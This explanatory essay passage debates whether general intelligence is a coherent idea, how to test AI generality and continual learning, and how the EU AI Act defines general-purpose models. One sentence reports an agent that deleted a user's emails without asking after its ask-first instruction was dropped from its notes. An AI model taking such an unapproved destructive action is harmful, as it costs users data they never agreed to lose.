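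Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory of history. People in the comparison group should therefore have the same tools.

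### Is general intelligence a confused idea?

The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks both sides are trying to define something that doesn't exist. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because the phrase refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialised. In his view, people seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

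Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argues that brains and large AI models are approximately *Turing machines*, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so in theory they could learn anything computable. He also thought it more telling that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

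In a paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors replied that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither of these arguments settles much. An old home computer is also approximately a Turing machine, but it can't learn unless someone writes a program that does, so this property can't be what makes people general. The fraction of all possible problems a system can solve is also a poor measure of generality. Nearly all of those problems are patternless noise, as the discussion of the No Free Lunch theorems showed, and failing at them has no practical consequence. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is stronger because it concerns what people actually do with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

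Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of general intelligence without claiming that humans are universal. Falcons dive through the air and sperm whales dive into the deep sea, but neither can do both. People have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales in machines they designed, though their ancestors never faced an engineering problem much harder than making a spear. On this view, generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess. The method behind AlphaGo couldn't go out and buy milk, but it was more general than Deep Blue because variants of it also learned chess and Atari video games.

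Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal theory of generality and no agreed way to count environments or challenges. This is a real gap, but comparisons of generality can still be meaningful, just as people could tell that one object was hotter than another long before they had a theory of heat.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. By their own account, this is closest to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want human performance as the benchmark. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". In some respects their goal is more ambitious than AGI, because the system would have to outperform people, not just match them.

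They also make a more substantial claim, that specialised systems will outperform general ones. Computing power is limited, and training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same parameters. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well because its designers built it for that purpose. They would not expect one system to be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

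This is probably right about many finished products, but it doesn't follow that the system that produces the specialists should also be specialised. People designed AlphaFold, and the same people could have learned to build something else. Broad models have also become more impressive since the paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI's Astra models have directed a robot around an unfamiliar kitchen, learned new games and supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that computer scientists had wanted for decades. A specialist with the same computing power might still do better at any one of these tasks.

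### Learning on the job

LeCun and Hassabis agreed at the start of 2026 that current models fell well short of people. Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum that they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). One common reason for thinking so is that models don't keep learning as they work. Developers train a model and then usually stop changing its parameters. The model can pick up new information during a conversation, but a later conversation starts with the same parameters and no record of the earlier one unless software supplies it.

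The zeros for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' table reflect this. One of their tests is whether a system can apply a user's preferences and corrections consistently over time without reminders. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are evidence against his claim about breakthroughs, but not his claim about learning.

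Several results from 2026 support the first complaint. Figure's engineers still had to train their robot for each new chore, and the OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails did so after its software condensed its notes and dropped the instruction to ask first. A human assistant might also delete emails without asking, but would be unlikely to forget such an instruction just because the day's notes had become too long.

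However, GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games as it played, without any change to its parameters. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, one of which preserved its reasoning between moves. Among the runs in which Astra solved a game with both, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved. Good records can therefore partly substitute for long-term learning. But ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a game, so a system could do well on it without improving from one game to the next.

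Learning something and keeping it are different abilities, and Burnell and colleagues suggest testing for failures of each. A person with severe amnesia may work out the rules of a new card game and play it well that evening, though they won't remember it the next day. It would be odd to say this person had no general ability, but they would struggle in a job that depended on experience. Similarly, the lack of lasting learning is a serious limit on today's models, but it doesn't show that they can't generalise.

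Testers could measure how much notes make up for this by giving a system an office job for three months, correcting its mistakes, and then comparing it with a fresh copy that received only the original's notes. If the two did equally well, the notes would contain everything useful that the system had learned. If both still repeated mistakes that a new employee would have stopped making after a week, notes would not be enough.

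Developers can also do the learning centrally. Drexler suggests combining data from many copies of a system, using it to train an improved version, and testing that version before release. This spreads useful experience to every copy. It works less well for knowledge that only one workplace needs, such as which supplier always delivers late. If people run the retraining, the company and its models together are doing the learning.

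### A legal definition of generality

The European Union had to define generality in law before researchers agreed on a definition. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "general-purpose AI models", defined as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers must, among other things, document these models, give information to businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. The definition is based on tasks and doesn't require a model to be able to learn new ones.

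The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn this into a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Regulators can make exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took ten times as many operations, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider further duties.

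Hernández-Orallo criticises definitions of this kind because they lack well-grounded accounts of ability and generality. It is unclear, for example, what counts as a "distinct" task. A program that translates between all 24 official EU languages could be doing one task or, if each direction counts separately, 552. Hernández-Orallo wants evaluators to measure a model's profile of abilities and derive its generality from that. The 552 translation tasks would then add little breadth, because they require similar abilities.

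The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of ability. Keeping GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 without any additional training computation. Computation is still a convenient test for a regulator, because a company can estimate it before training starts. An ability profile requires a finished model and a lot of testing, and a company might tune its model to score just below a threshold. The Act is also partly concerned with models that many other businesses build on, and faults in such a model can spread widely whether or not it could learn a new job.
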